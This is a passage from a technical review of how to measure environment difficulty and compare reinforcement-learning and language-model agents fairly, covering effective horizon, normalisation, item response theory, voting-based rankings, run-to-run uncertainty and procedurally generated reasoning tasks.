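- **The suboptimality gap** is the return an agent loses by taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards: Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). Here V\* is the best return available from s, and Q\* is the best return available after taking a. If the gaps are small, an agent needs many attempts to tell good actions from bad ones. Researchers add up 1/Δ to get a single number.

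Neither is enough alone, since diameter ignores the rewards and the gaps ignore how hard it is to reach a state.

The effective horizon, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan introduced, tries to capture the whole difficulty of learning by random exploration. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, there are Aᵀ sequences of actions, and in the worst case an agent has to try a large share of them. Most environments are much kinder than that. Suppose an agent tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average return, and does the same again from the next state. If m_k is the smallest number of repetitions that finds an optimal policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

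H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

and the method needs T²Aᴴ steps. If there are four actions and 16 repetitions are enough with k = 1, for example, that choice gives 1 + log₄ 16 = 3.

If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about as long as the episode and the task is as hard as it can be, but H stays small even in a long episode if every correct action earns a reward. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2. The formula then gives about 180 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10²⁵, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

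Across the 155 environments, the prediction from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. For four older predictions, the correlation with PPO's steps ranged from 0.24 to 0.69. The effective horizon predicted how many steps each algorithm needed about as well as the other algorithm's step count did. It works partly because, in about two-thirds of the environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if all its later actions were random.

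A researcher could check a setting by calculating the effective horizon, H, at each value, but only in a small environment. The calculation needs a complete list of states, and some of the shortened games already had tens of millions. Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that H does not account for generalisation, meaning an agent's ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one. H can indicate how hard a level is to learn from scratch, but not how hard it is for an agent that has trained on other levels.

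### One task, two kinds of observation

None of these theoretical measures depends on what the agent sees. Changing the background video in the Distracting Control Suite leaves every state, action and reward unchanged, so the diameter and the gaps stay the same even though agents' scores fall sharply.

In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) examined how much the form of the observations affects difficulty. Their software library, Pharos, calculates tabular hardness measures for environments with millions of states and lets researchers change the observations without changing the task. They generated many variants of four environments: a simple grid, a slippery-ice grid called Frozen Lake, and versions of the Atari games *Freeway* and *Breakout*. They trained DQN on each variant twice, once with images and once with a list of numbers that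 fully describes the state.

The kind of observation changed the difficulty. Agents did worse with images than with numbers in the simple grid, but they did better with images in *Freeway* and *Breakout*, perhaps because a long list of numbers describing many objects is hard for a network to use.

Conserva and colleagues then tried to use the diameter, the gaps and the effective horizon to predict how much return the agents lost during training. R² is the share of the variation between runs that a prediction accounts for.

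| Runs used to fit the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 0.09 |
| Numerical observations only | 0.6 |
| Image observations only | 0.3 |
| Frozen Lake only | 0.96 |
| *Breakout* only | 0.92 |
| *Freeway* only | 0.67 |
| Simple grid only | 0.42 |

A separate prediction for each environment has more values to adjust, so some of its better fit is expected. It is more telling that the useful predictors differed between environments. They were all three measures in Frozen Lake, but only the kind of observation in *Freeway*. Four environments are a small sample, but agents trained with PPO gave similar results, and the two algorithms' performance had a correlation of 0.81.

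A setting that raises difficulty smoothly for agents that receive coordinates may affect agents that receive images differently. Enlarging a grid, for example, adds states for both, but it also makes every object smaller in an image of fixed size.

### How much an agent loses between contexts

All the measures so far give each task a difficulty of its own. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, instead measure how much a policy loses when it moves from the context it trained on to another. Let J(c, π) be the expected return of policy π in context c, and let Π(c) be the set of policies that training in c might produce, for example with different random seeds. The loss from context 1 to context 2 is

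D(1; 2) = max over π in Π(1) of [J(1, π) − J(2, π)]

No policy in the set loses more than this maximum. A small example from Cho and colleagues shows that the loss can differ by direction. The agent chooses once between A and B, and training in either context might produce a policy that always chooses A or one that always chooses B.

| | Reward in context 1 | Reward in context 2 | Loss from 1 to 2 | Loss from 2 to 1 |
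|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Always B | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| Largest loss | | | 5 | 8 |

If the researcher can tolerate a loss of 6, training in context 1 is good enough for context 2, but not the reverse. An ordinary distance between the two contexts can't capture this asymmetry, because a distance is the same in both directions. Researchers should therefore test the move from easy to hard levels of a difficulty setting separately from the move from hard to easy ones.

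A training context "covers" every context where the loss stays within the tolerance. Task-space complexity is the smallest number of training contexts that together cover the whole range. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1, a policy loses 100 points per unit of change in its worst direction, and the tolerance is 10 points. Each training context then covers 0.1 on either side, so five are enough. With two settings, halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of training contexts needed.

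Cho and colleagues applied this to CartPole on a 20 × 20 grid of contexts, with poles from 0.25 to 5 metres long and carts from 0.5 to 10 kg. They trained five PPO policies in each context, all of which could observe the pole length and the cart's mass, and allowed a loss of 100 points. When they measured the loss between contexts directly, 31 training contexts covered the grid. They chose these by repeatedly picking the context that covered the most remaining ones, so a smaller set may exist.

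Measuring every pair of contexts takes too long on a large grid, so the team also tested a shortcut that estimates how fast the loss grows around each context and assumes that the context covers a circle. With circles, the same procedure needed 229 contexts, while picking uncovered contexts at random needed about 290. The shortcut's estimates were reliable but very conservative. In a test on contexts between the grid points, 4,557 of 4,580 stayed within the tolerance, and around one plotted context, the covered region stretched much further along the cart-mass axis than the circle did. A researcher with a few hundred contexts can measure the losses directly, which also used fewer resources here.

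As with the generalisation gap, researchers need to report the scores too. Policies that score badly everywhere can lose little when they are transferred, so a single context may appear to cover the whole range. Cho and colleagues also stress that the loss describes how particular policies transfer, not how different the tasks are. Moving a box to the left and moving it to the right are mirror images, but a policy that does not exploit the symmetry may fail completely when the direction changes.

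### Comparing unlike agents

Since no single measure is reliable, a practical check is to test several unlike agents at each value of the setting and see whether their scores fall in the same order:

1. Pick about five values of the setting and generate several hundred levels at each, keeping everything else the same.
2. Choose agents that differ in algorithm, network and kind of observation. Add random play and, if possible, a hand-written program that solves the task or a group of people.
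3. Train the learning agents on levels from the whole range, so that a low score at one value is not simply due to unfamiliar levels.
4. Test every agent on the same new levels. If the setting also changes the highest or lowest possible score, rescale the results at each value.
5. Repeat the training with other random seeds to find out how much the scores vary by chance.

The following invented results give the percentage of levels solved.

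| Agent | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, images | 95 | 88 | 71 | 52 | 30 |
| DQN, coordinates | 90 | 84 | 59 | 70 | 41 |
| Hand-written program | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Random play | 31 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Settings 1, 2 and 5 are in a consistent order across agents, except that the hand-written program scores the same on 1 and 2. The order of settings 3 and 4 is not consistent, because DQN does better on 4 than on 3. If this reversal persists with new training seeds, the researcher should not treat 4 as harder than 3 for agents in general. The change from 3 to 4 probably affects two properties at once, such as path length and how crowded the picture is, and the researcher could vary them separately. The rank correlation between DQN's failure rate and the setting is still 0.9 despite the reversal, so it is better to look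 at the scores themselves than to rely on the correlation.

The agents need to differ because similar agents can share a weakness. If they had all learned *Pong* by watching the opponent's paddle, for example, freezing that paddle would look like an increase in difficulty. The hand-written program is included to check that the levels can be solved in the time allowed. Its score hardly changes in the table, so nearly all of them can. If its score had dropped along with the agents' scores, the likely cause would have been impossible levels or too short a step limit.

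Settings can have the same order of difficulty for different agents and still be unevenly spaced. PPO loses 7 points between settings 1 and 2 and 22 between settings 4 and 5, while random play loses 9 and 4 points over the same steps. Putting the settings on a common scale requires a statistical model that covers both agents and levels, such as item response theory from educational testing.

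## Comparing agents across environments with different difficulty scales

A difficulty setting ranks levels only within its own environment, so "hard" in Procgen has no fixed relation to "hard" in Google Research Football.

The same problem arises within a single suite if each task has its own rule for difficulty. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents eight simulated robot tasks in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. Each task has three difficulty levels. In one task, higher levels bring smaller goals and more hazards. In another, a walking robot must keep one more leg off the ground at each level. The researchers counted the tasks on which each algorithm earned the highest reward of any safe method. PPOLag won two tasks at level 1 and none at levels 2 and 3, while FOCOPS won one task at level 1, two at level 2 and three at level 3.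 Testing only at level 1 would have put PPOLag ahead of FOCOPS.

Studies also differ in the number of training levels and training steps, and in the range of test levels. Mohanty and colleagues report that in the 2020 Procgen competition, the team that came second with unlimited training levels came eighth with 200, and the team that came seventh with unlimited levels came second with 200. Teams could enter different code for the two conditions, so the number of levels may not fully explain the changes in ranking.

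### Normalised return

Researchers usually rescale scores before averaging them over environments. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues define the normalised return as

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the agent's average return, and R_min and R_max are constants for each game. R_min is the score of a policy trained with the image masked out. In 11 of the 16 games, R_max is simply the highest possible reward. In three others, the team generated many levels and averaged the highest reward achievable on each. *StarPilot* and *FruitBot* have no obvious practical maximum, so the team used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual amount of training.

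The choice of constants can decide which agent comes first. In this invented case, both minimums are 0 and the first environment's maximum is 10.

| Agent | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Average if the second maximum is 40 | Average if the second maximum is 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 20 | 0.650 | 0.757 |
| Y | 6 | 26 | 0.625 | 0.764 |

The difference between two agents' normalised scores is their raw difference divided by R_max − R_min, so the same raw lead counts for more in an environment with a narrower range. For example, if agent X leads agent Y by 2 points in environment 1, where the range is 10, that lead is worth 0.2. If Y leads X by 6 points in environment 2, where R_min is 0, that lead is worth 0.15 when R_max is 40 and 0.214 when R_max is 28. X therefore has the higher average normalised score when R_max in environment 2 is 40, and Y has the higher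 average when it is 28, although neither agent plays any differently. The ranking changes at an R_max of 30.

Normalised scores from two studies can be compared only if both use the same normalisation constants, and Procgen has separate constants for its easy and hard modes. An average of 10 points in *Miner* becomes 0.74 with the easy constants and 0.46 with the hard ones. Even with the right constants, a score of 0.5 in two games means only that the agent is halfway between two reference points in each, not that the games are equally difficult.

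Some studies rescale an agent's scores relative to another agent's performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that Procgen scores rescaled relative to PPO include a few very large values, so a few games can determine the average. It recommends using fixed minimum and maximum scores instead.

Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, with no upper limit. Two of the methods that Agarwal and colleagues examined scored above 50 in *James Bond*. In a set of 55 games, an agent that scored 50 in *James Bond* and played the other 54 at random would average 0.91.

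### Floor and ceiling effects

Rescaling scores can't distinguish agents in an environment that is too easy or too hard for all of them. Suppose two agents score 0.6 and 0.4 in one environment and 1.0 in each of four others. Their averages are 0.92 and 0.88, so including the four easy environments shrinks the difference from 0.2 to 0.04.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) collected published results for about 40 learning methods on 49 Atari games. It counted a score at or above human level as a pass. Every method failed seven of the games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, and every method passed *Krull*. The methods' raw scores on these games may still differ, but the pass mark hides this.

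When agents' scores are bunched together, a researcher can adjust the difficulty until the scores spread out. The researcher should choose the setting using agents that are not part of the comparison. Otherwise, the choice may favour one of the agents being compared.

### Tuning on the test settings

Learning algorithms have settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists careless treatment of them as a leading cause of bias in the field. It advises against reporting results for the best hyperparameters found in each environment, and warns that default values are not always fair to the methods being compared.

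Changing one hyperparameter can reverse a ranking. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened this limit from 0.3 to 0.1 in a task where a robot pushes a block, the rewards of three algorithms rose from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS.

Picking the best result from several hyperparameter configurations can also inflate scores by chance. The published Atari scores for SUNRISE are the best of eight configurations, chosen separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same procedure to DER, an older method, but varied a hyperparameter that had no effect. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over DER. The published scores for another method, CURL, are the highest of ten evaluations during training. Scored the same way, DER far exceeded CURL's published results.

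With adjustable environments, a researcher can tune an agent to the test range or choose the range in which it looks best. To prevent both, the researcher can divide the contexts into separate sets for training, tuning and testing, and fix the test set before seeing any results. In a test of extrapolation, the tuning contexts should lie outside the training range and not overlap with the test contexts. For example, if the agent trains on mazes up to 9 × 9, the researcher could tune it on 11 × 11 mazes and test it on mazes of 15 × 15 and larger.

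The Procgen competition hid four games from the entrants. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on the hidden games. However, a team's final score was the highest of three trials. If trial scores are normally distributed, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule favours erratic methods over consistent ones.

### Uncertainty from few training runs

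Training the same algorithm twice with different random seeds gives two different agents, and sometimes one of them learns almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues studied this variation on 26 Atari games with a budget of 100,000 steps per game. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times, then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical study would have reported.

Most earlier studies used three or five runs and reported the median score over games. With so few runs, medians varied enough to put the algorithms in the wrong order. A study needed about 25 runs to confirm a true 25% improvement in the median, and about 100 to confirm a 10% improvement.

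Since few laboratories can afford that many, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, calculated as follows:

1. For each environment, draw as many runs as there are real ones, at random and with replacement.
2. Calculate the summary score from all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This method works well with about ten runs per environment, but with three runs the interval is too narrow. The interval also covers only the variation between training runs. One that also accounts for the choice of environments is much wider.

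They also recommend other summaries. Suppose eight runs have normalised scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 12.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all the scores | 1.81 |
| Median | Average the middle two scores | 0.35 |
| Interquartile mean | Drop the top and bottom quarters, then average the rest | 0.40 |
| Optimality gap | Average the amount by which each run falls short of 1 | 0.56 |

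The single score of 12 dominates the mean, while the median ignores most of the runs. The interquartile mean avoids both problems and needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. But it works better for a suite of separate games than for a range of difficulties. If a researcher pools scores from easy to hard levels, scores from the hardest levels will usually fall in the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out.

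Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the probability that one method outscores another on a randomly chosen task. This probability was only 50–70% for several published claims of progress on Procgen, and 40–50% for UCB-DrAC against PLR, the method it had supposedly improved on.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how many runs their robot tasks need. With two runs, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction. This margin fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five, and changed little after that. On the hardest tasks, the margin was still about 30% with 20 runs because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few happened to have similar scores, so a narrow interval from three runs is weak evidence of reliability.

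### Item response theory

Normalisation depends on constants that the researcher supplies. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Each agent passes or fails each of a set of items. An item can be a whole game, or one environment at one difficulty setting. The probability that an agent passes item i is

P(pass) = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination aᵢ determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, and cᵢ is the chance that a very weak agent passes by luck. If cᵢ is 0, an agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time.

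Suppose an agent has an ability of 1 and cᵢ is 0. If aᵢ is 2, the agent has an 88% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. If aᵢ is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a pass is much weaker evidence of ability.

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, whichever environment an item comes from. If 15 × 15 mazes and a football opponent set to 0.6 both have an estimated difficulty of 0.8, they are about equally hard for the agents in the sample. This comparison requires the same agents, or at least overlapping groups, to have attempted both. If one group plays only mazes and another plays only football, a difference in results could come from the agents or the environments.

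Researchers know neither the abilities nor the item values at the start, so a program alternates between estimating each. It begins with rough ability estimates, such as the number of items each agent passed, and finds the item values that best fit the results. It then uses those values to improve the ability estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit is good enough.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted the model, with cᵢ set to 0, to the 41 Atari games that some methods passed and others failed. They also fitted it to 154 game variants from a 2015 competition in general video game playing, in which 23 programs played games they had not seen before. Unlike the Atari methods, these programs could use a simulator to look ahead. A program passed a variant if it won at least as many attempts as it lost.

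Discrimination was positive in 37 of the Atari games and 148 of the competition variants. In the others it was negative, so weaker agents were more likely to pass. Atari *Tennis* had the highest difficulty (bᵢ = 8.22) but a negative discrimination (aᵢ = −0.13). Under the formula, an agent of ability 0 has a 74% chance of passing it, and a stronger agent has a lower chance. A high bᵢ therefore does not mean a game is hard when aᵢ is negative. In *Tennis*, an agent can avoid large losses by never serving, which may explain why weak agents did well.

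The estimated abilities ranked the agents in almost the same order as their average scores. The model was mainly useful for what it showed about the games and the pattern of each agent's successes. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo plotted each agent's results against estimated difficulty to get a performance curve across many games. They call an agent general if its results vary little among games of similar difficulty. A pocket calculator that fails only on very large numbers is general in this sense, but one that can multiply only even numbers is not. Generality had almost no correlation with ability in either set of games, so the better agents had apparently not improved by specialising.

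The model uses a single ability to account for an agent's results. This assumption fails for an agent with good reflexes and no memory if some games need reflexes and others need memory. In the Atari data, each method trained separately on each game, so the ability estimate describes a learning algorithm, not one trained agent that can play them all.

The model is a poor choice for comparing a few agents. If five agents each have an 80% chance of passing a game, there is a 33% chance that all of them pass, and the model then can't estimate the game's difficulty. With 40 such agents, at least one will almost certainly fail. The competition had 23 programs, and its estimated difficulties still ranged from −30 to 85, far beyond any plausible ability, so the extreme values should not be taken literally.

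The estimates also depend on which agents are in the sample, so adding an agent can change the estimated ability of an existing one. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest publishing the item values, keeping them fixed when testing new agents, and refitting them from time to time. A researcher with three new agents could then use values estimated from a larger group.

### Measurement layouts

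*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) defines a measurement layout as a network of equations that connects a level's features, an agent's abilities and the agent's chance of success. A program then infers the abilities that best explain the agent's successes and failures. This method needs results from only one agent, but the researcher must know what makes each level hard.

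They applied this to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a 3D arena. For each of 69 tasks, they recorded the reward's size and distance, and whether it was to the left, to the right or behind. In simplified form, their layout is

P(success) ≈ S(navigation ability − distance and position of reward) × S(visual ability − smallness of reward)

S is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The full version also includes a bias towards left or right and a value for unexplained noise. The two parts are multiplied because an agent needs both abilities. An agent with a 90% chance of navigating to a reward but a 20% chance of seeing it succeeds 18% of the time.

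The abilities have the same units as the features, so navigation ability, which runs from 0 to 5.3, represents how distant a reward the agent can reach. One entrant, *Juohmaru*, succeeded in 54% of the tasks and had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 (standard deviation 1.1). It did worse as rewards became smaller and more distant. Another, *sparklemotion*, succeeded in 36% but did not follow this pattern, and its estimated navigation ability was only 0.4.

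To check the estimates, Burden and colleagues left out a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results on them. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of tasks, these were better than predictions based on the agent's overall success rate.

In a second experiment, one team invented results for 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from the results. The tasks tested whether an agent understands that a hidden object still exists. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, but did not identify those that went to where the reward had last been visible. It also misjudged an agent that could find hidden objects only under cups, because the layout had no feature for the type of task. A wrong or missing feature can therefore produce a convincing but false account of what an agent can do.

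Researchers can use a layout to compare agents across environments only if its features mean the same thing in each. The same distance in metres may require different skills in an open arena and in a maze. The method also needs many varied levels to make up for having only one agent. If distant rewards are always small, researchers can't tell poor navigation from poor eyesight. Parameter-controlled generation helps because it lets them vary reward size and distance independently.

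### Ranks, votes and games

If researchers can't justify a common scale, they can rank the agents within each environment and combine only the ranks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each environment as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. In the invented case of agents X and Y, each agent wins one vote, so they tie whatever the maximums are.

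With more agents, the result depends on the voting rule. Lanctot and colleagues compare rules by three properties:

- **Condorcet consistency:** If an agent beats every other agent in a majority of environments, it comes first.
- **Clone consistency:** Adding near copies of an agent doesn't change the winner.
- **Population consistency:** If two separate sets of environments have the same winner, so does the combined set.

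No rule that always gives a definite result can have both the first and third properties. Maximal lotteries, a rule that can give several winners with different probabilities, has all three.

Lanctot and colleagues used nine rules to rank eight agents on 54 Atari games. Rainbow came first under all nine. Only A3C changed position relative to the others, ranging from second to fifth. It ranked highest under rules that reward first places, because it was the best agent in many games but weak in others.

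Ranking agents within each environment discards the size of the differences between them. A lead of 0.1% counts as much as one of 50%, and if there were only a few training runs, chance may decide which of two close agents ranks higher. Adjustable environments can also receive too much weight. If a suite includes mazes at ten sizes and football at one difficulty setting, mazes count ten times and football counts once. The researcher can correct this by giving each maze size a tenth of the weight given to football.

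Elo, the rating system used in chess, needs only wins and losses, but near copies of an agent can distort it. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C in only 63% of games. Elo also can't represent cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced Nash averaging, which treats the comparison as a game between two players. One player chooses an agent to maximise the score, and the other chooses an environment to minimise it. Each player can choose at random, with set probabilities. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing these probabilities, and each agent's rating is its average score across environments, weighted by the environment player's probabilities. Adding copies of an environment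 or an agent doesn't change the ratings, so ten similar maze sizes would not count ten times. On Atari, the paper found that human players tied with the best agents.

Nash averaging still needs a common scale. With raw Atari scores, the environment player would always choose *Skiing*, where every agent scores below −10,000, so Lanctot and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The equilibrium then used only four of the 54 games and gave a four-way tie for first place. When they added human and random players, the equilibrium again used four games, but only *Breakout* was in both sets. Lowering the second environment's maximum from 40 to 28 leaves X and Y tied under Nash averaging, but raises the first environment's weight from 43% to 52%.

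*Nash without Numbers* (2026) removes the need for normalised scores by giving each agent one of four grades in each game, based on which quarter of the ranking it falls in. Grades keep more information than a win or loss, but they still depend on which other agents took part.

No ranking method suits every purpose, so researchers can apply several and see whether the ranking changes. A ranking that stays the same is less likely to be a product of the method. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) makes this comparison for a contest between language-model agents. One experimental voting method ordered the full set of entries differently, but Elo and all the voting methods agreed on the top three of the final six.

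### What a comparison should report

For readers to judge whether a comparison across environments is valid, the report should include:

- the version of each environment and all its settings, including time limits
- the training and test contexts, and whether each test is interpolation, a new combination or extrapolation
- the number of training levels, training steps and runs for each agent
- how the researchers chose hyperparameters, how many configurations they tried for each method, and which contexts they used
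- how each agent picked its actions in the test, and whether the score comes from the end of training or from the best moment
- raw training and test scores with confidence intervals, since a random policy can have a generalisation gap of zero
- the scores of random play and a strong reference agent at every setting
- the normalisation constants, the method of combining environments, and whether another reasonable choice changes the ranking.

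The researchers should also publish whole performance curves, because the choice of test range, like the choice of normalisation constants, can determine how agents rank. These invented results give the percentage of levels solved.

| Agent | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Average of 1–3 | Average of 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 79 | 62 |
| B | 85 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 76 | 68 |

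Agent A has the higher average if the test stops at setting 3, and B does if it includes setting 4. Neither average alone shows the more useful result, that A is better on easy levels and B copes better as they get harder. A reader who needs an agent for easy levels could use the curves to choose A even if the report ranked B first.

Curves from two environments still have different horizontal axes. Item response theory can replace both axes with estimated difficulty if enough agents have attempted the levels. With fewer agents, a researcher could plot each agent's score against that of a fixed, publicly available reference agent at the same setting. This shows where an agent starts to do better or worse than the reference, but any weakness peculiar to the reference agent distorts the comparison.

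A full set of curves takes more space than a single number but usually requires little extra computing, because the researcher only has to test agents that are already trained. Publishing the results for each run and setting also lets other researchers apply different constants, intervals or voting rules later. Agarwal and colleagues were able to re-examine the published claims about Procgen because other research teams had given them the scores of individual runs.

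## Applying the same controls to language-model agents

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. Many developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model receives a problem, writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and earns a reward if a program verifies the answer. When a generator produces the problems, each problem is a level, and the generator's settings and seed are its context.

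An agent trained from scratch on Procgen seeds 0 to 199 has not trained on seed 200. But when researchers train a language model on 200 puzzles, they know only what this last stage of training added, so they can't rule out that the model read the test puzzles, or their solutions, during pretraining.

### What counts as unseen

Contamination occurs when test problems, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. It can inflate a score just as memorising levels can, but it is harder to measure because developers often keep their pretraining data secret. Outsiders then can't tell which problems were in the training set, so they can't calculate a generalisation gap.

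*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports indirect signs of contamination in AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier. Language models scored lower on the 2025 problems, possibly because their training data included the 2024 ones.

Freshly generated problems are very unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data, but the model may still have trained on the same type of problem. For example, a Sudoku grid can be new to a model trained on thousands of pages about solving Sudoku. Researchers therefore need to say whether the type of problem is new or only the specific test problems are.

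In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 100 small games based on popular ones from app stores, with people testing and correcting them. They keep 90% of the games private. Seven models and 106 people played for two minutes of game time per game, and the game paused every second so that the models could respond. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are older than the leading models of late 2026. The games had new code but existing genres, so the test limits contamination without removing it.

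### Generators with adjustable difficulty

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 problem generators, each with a program that checks answers. Researchers can set three kinds of parameter. Difficulty parameters include the number of nodes in a graph or letters in a word. Structural parameters change basic properties of the problem, such as its number of dimensions or the types of constraint. Stylistic parameters change the wording or variable names and, like the wall colours of a maze, are not meant to affect difficulty.

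The team tested several models on an easy and a hard version of each task. The table shows how much accuracy fell from easy to hard for two models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

| Type of task | Drop for o3-mini (%) | Drop for DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9 | 61.8 |
| Graphs | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Geometry | 33.1 | 11.8 |
| Algorithms | 25.6 | 27.9 |

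Stojanovski and colleagues call this a "difficulty cliff", but two settings can't distinguish a cliff from a steady slope.

They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy in algebra from 24% to 53% and in geometry from 1% to 23%. But its accuracy on a set of abstract visual puzzles written as text fell from 6.5% to about 4% after training on either algebra or games.

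In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 such generators, which they call environments, and gave each a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. They designed the levels so that anyone who can solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. For example, a method that sorts any list of 11 numbers can sort a list of ten, because one can add an extra number, sort the list, and then remove that number. This reasoning holds for a method that always works, but a model that makes occasional mistakes may solve a harder problem and fail an easier one, so the order of difficulty still needs testing.

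During training, difficulty adapts to the model separately in each environment:

1. The range of levels starts at 0 only.
2. Each new problem gets a level drawn at random from the current range.
3. After enough attempts at the highest level in the range, the program checks the model's accuracy there. If it is at least 90%, the range extends upwards by one level.
4. Once the range reaches a set width, the lowest level drops out each time a new one is added.

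After 400 training steps, the highest level reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments, so the levels have no common scale. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results, even though this range covered every level the adaptive method had used.

Zeng and colleagues tested generalisation by holding out 50 environments and training four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. For every model, accuracy on the held-out environments rose with the number of training environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from more varied tasks rather than more problems of one kind.

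Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments also raised its average score on six standard tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's previous reinforcement learning instead added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute. The held-out environments were new to this stage of training, but many environments in the collection come from programming competitions and classic puzzles, which pretraining may well have covered.

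*TRON* (2026) applies the same approach to images, with 520 environments that generate visual problems and adjust their difficulty as the model learns.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

Many difficulty settings also make a task longer, and a longer task offers more chances to fail. If an agent must get every one of n steps right, and gets each right with probability p regardless of the others, then

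P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Its success rate falls to 36% for 20 steps and 8% for 50, although it is no worse at any single step.

The formula also gives the task length that an agent completes half the time, which is log 0.5 / log p. This is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. It also found that real models' accuracy varies from step to step, and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

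The effect is especially strong in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum. The table applies the formula to two imaginary players of constant skill.

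| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move (%) | Success at 99.9% per move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 | 94 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 |

Plotting the logarithm of the success rate against the number of moves shows whether a player's error rate per move changes as the puzzle grows. The line is straight if the error rate stays constant and bends downwards if it rises. This is a better check than plotting results against the number of disks, which makes the first player's performance appear to collapse suddenly between six and eight disks.

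### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers made each puzzle larger while keeping its rules the same, and a simulator checked every move.
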